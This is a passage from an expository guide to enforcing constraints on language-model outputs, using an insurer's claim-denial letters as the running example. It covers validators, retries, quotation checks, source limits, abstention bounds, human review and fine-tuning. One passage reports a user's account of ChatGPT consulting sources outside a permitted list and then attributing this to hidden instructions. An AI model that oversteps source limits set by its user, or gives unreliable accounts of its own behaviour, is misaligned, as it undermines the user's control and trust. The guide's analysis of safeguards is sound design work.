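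With a 1-billion-parameter model, drafting raised the share of grade-school math answers that were both correct and in the right format from 15.2% to 39.0%. The average over six models and four tests rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. Lee and colleagues also found that using two passes recovered most of the performance lost when a format was requested. Similarly, models under a ban wrote fuller answers when they answered first and rewrote afterward.

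Drafting guarantees no more than the mask does. If the draft contains "30 days", the final version will probably repeat it in the correct format. The second pass may also miscopy a correct draft, and it takes extra time.

### Filled fields and repeated attempts

The simplest way to get the deadline right is to have software copy the number into a fixed sentence instead of letting the model write it. A template like this would have included the time limit for suing that MetLife's letter to Santana-Díaz left out.

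This works only if the database is correct and the claim is linked to the right product, and it guarantees only that one sentence. The model could still tell the customer elsewhere in the letter to "write to us within a month". The insurer can put the correct deadline in the prompt and reject drafts that mention any other period, but a search for such phrases will miss some wordings.

A *validator* is a program that checks a finished draft. When a draft fails, the software asks the model for another. This guarantees that no letter goes out unless it passes the check, but not that any draft will pass. If the model writes "14" only 6% of the time and the drafts are independent, it needs about 17 drafts on average, and the chance that the first ten all fail is

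0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

Discarding failed drafts, unlike masking, doesn't distort the relative probabilities of the texts that pass. Telling the model what was wrong is usually quicker than starting over. Tam and colleagues improved scores in some formats by having a model reformat answers that software couldn't read. The insurer should still limit attempts and send the claim to a person if they all fail.

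Retrying is riskier when the validator makes mistakes. Suppose the validator is the judge from the previous section, which flags 80% of bad letters and 5% of good ones. If the drafting model gets the deadline right 6% of the time, then for each draft

chance of a good letter that passes = 0.06 × 0.95 = 0.057

chance of a bad letter that passes = 0.94 × 0.20 = 0.188

About 77% of the letters that pass will have the wrong deadline. Even though the check rejects 80% of bad letters, retrying until something passes gives bad letters many chances to get through.

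### Quotations and permitted sources

The insurer could require the model to quote the clause that supports each statement, and have a program check that the quoted words appear in the policy. If the program checks the right version of the policy, this guarantees that the model didn't invent the quotation, but not that the quotation supports the statement. For example, if the policy gives customers 30 days to pay a late premium, the model could quote "within 30 days" in a sentence about appeals and pass the check. A quotation can also stop just before an exception. Requiring the whole clause would help with that, and would let a reader see what the clause is about.

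Safeguards may not work together. Claude can cite passages from supplied documents, but Anthropic's service returns an error if a developer turns on both citations and a JSON schema in the same request. Anthropic documents a separate way to get a citation for each value.

Other rules limit which sources a model may consult. Dennis Kennedy, who writes about AI in legal work, built a daily news briefing in ChatGPT with a list of permitted sources. In *The Door in the Hallway* (Kennedy, 2026), he reports seeing in its displayed reasoning that ChatGPT was checking sources outside the list. When he asked why, it got stuck in what he calls a "failure loop". He then asked it for a blog post about the session and published the result unedited.

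In the post, ChatGPT attributed its behaviour to hidden instructions. That isn't good evidence of the cause, since models can describe their own behaviour incorrectly and this is one person's account of one session. But the remedy recommended in the post, putting the limit outside the model, is sensible. If the software can retrieve only approved sources, the model can't open any others, however it interprets its instructions.

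This guarantees only what the model can look up. It can still add material from its training data, as the models in the Bangladeshi law study did when they cited Indian statutes.

### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. The insurer could give each draft a confidence score, send only the drafts above a threshold, and check a random sample of those to estimate an upper limit on their error rate. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1%, by the 3/n rule.

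The insurer has to fix the threshold before this test. If it tries ten thresholds on the same test letters and keeps one that happens to show no errors, it has given itself ten chances of a lucky result. One remedy is to divide the 5% risk of a misleading result among the ten thresholds. For 300 error-free drafts above the chosen threshold, the limit then comes from

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 / 10

p ≈ 5.3 / 300 ≈ 1.8%

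Like the earlier bounds, this one holds only if future claims resemble the test claims, and the errors could still be concentrated among the 14-day customers.

The choice of confidence score also matters a lot. The model's own probability would be a poor choice, because the model assigns 0.90 to the wrong deadline. A better signal might be whether two separate methods of reading the policy give the same number. The insurer should also report how many claims it passes to people, since a system that abstains on almost everything can meet nearly any bound.

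### Human review

Human review doesn't guarantee anything by itself, because people also miss errors. It works only if the reviewer can see what is wrong, so the software should display the relevant policy clause next to the deadline. A reviewer who sees only a finished news briefing may not be able to tell that the assistant looked at a forbidden source.

The insurer can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing in letters with known errors. Suppose the model gets 20% of the 14-day letters wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those errors. Then 2% of the 14-day letters still go out with the wrong date. A second reviewer who also catches 90% would reduce this to 0.2% if the two missed errors independently, but they may well miss the same ones.

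Reviewers probably pay less attention when nearly every letter is right, so it might be better to have them read fewer letters more carefully, starting with those about unusual products and those that an automatic check has flagged.

### Why judgement resists enforcement

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) explains that masking works for any constraint where software can determine the permitted next tokens from the text so far. "Explain the denial clearly" isn't such a constraint, and no program can reliably tell whether even a finished letter meets it. A perfect judge of finished letters still wouldn't be enough, because almost any half-written letter could become a clear one, so the mask would have little to block until the end.

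A validator only needs to judge the finished letter, but for a rule like this the validator has to be a person or another model, and both make mistakes. More checks can make failures rarer but not impossible.

Deployers can enforce parts of such a rule. The insurer could require the model to choose the reason for the denial from a fixed list, quote a complete clause and mention every document the customer sent. A program can check the first two fully and the third roughly. But a letter could pass all of these checks and still mislead the customer about why the insurer denied the claim, so someone has to read the explanation.

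### What fine-tuning adds

When a validator enforces the constraint, fine-tuning can reduce the number of drafts the model has to generate. If 40% of its drafts pass, it needs about 250 drafts to produce 100 accepted letters. Fine-tuning that raises the pass rate to 93% reduces that to about 108.

Training can also improve the text that a mask permits. Tuccio and colleagues trained adapters for Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters while a mask was active, on tasks such as sorting scientific papers into categories. Each prompt contained a few fixed examples, but the researchers used no correct answers for the training inputs. They rewarded an output if the original model assigned it a high probability and could reconstruct the input from it. On average, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher than the untrained models under the same mask. Because the mask guaranteed that every output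 was valid, training improved only the choice among valid outputs.

Fine-tuning matters most where the checks are imperfect. When the drafting model gave the right deadline 6% of the time, 77% of the letters that passed the judge described above had the wrong deadline. If training raised the model's accuracy to 94%, about 1.3% of the letters that passed would be wrong. The insurer doesn't need this improvement for the deadline if software fills it in. It has no such alternative for the explanation of the denial, so better drafts would mean fewer bad letters for its reviewers to miss.
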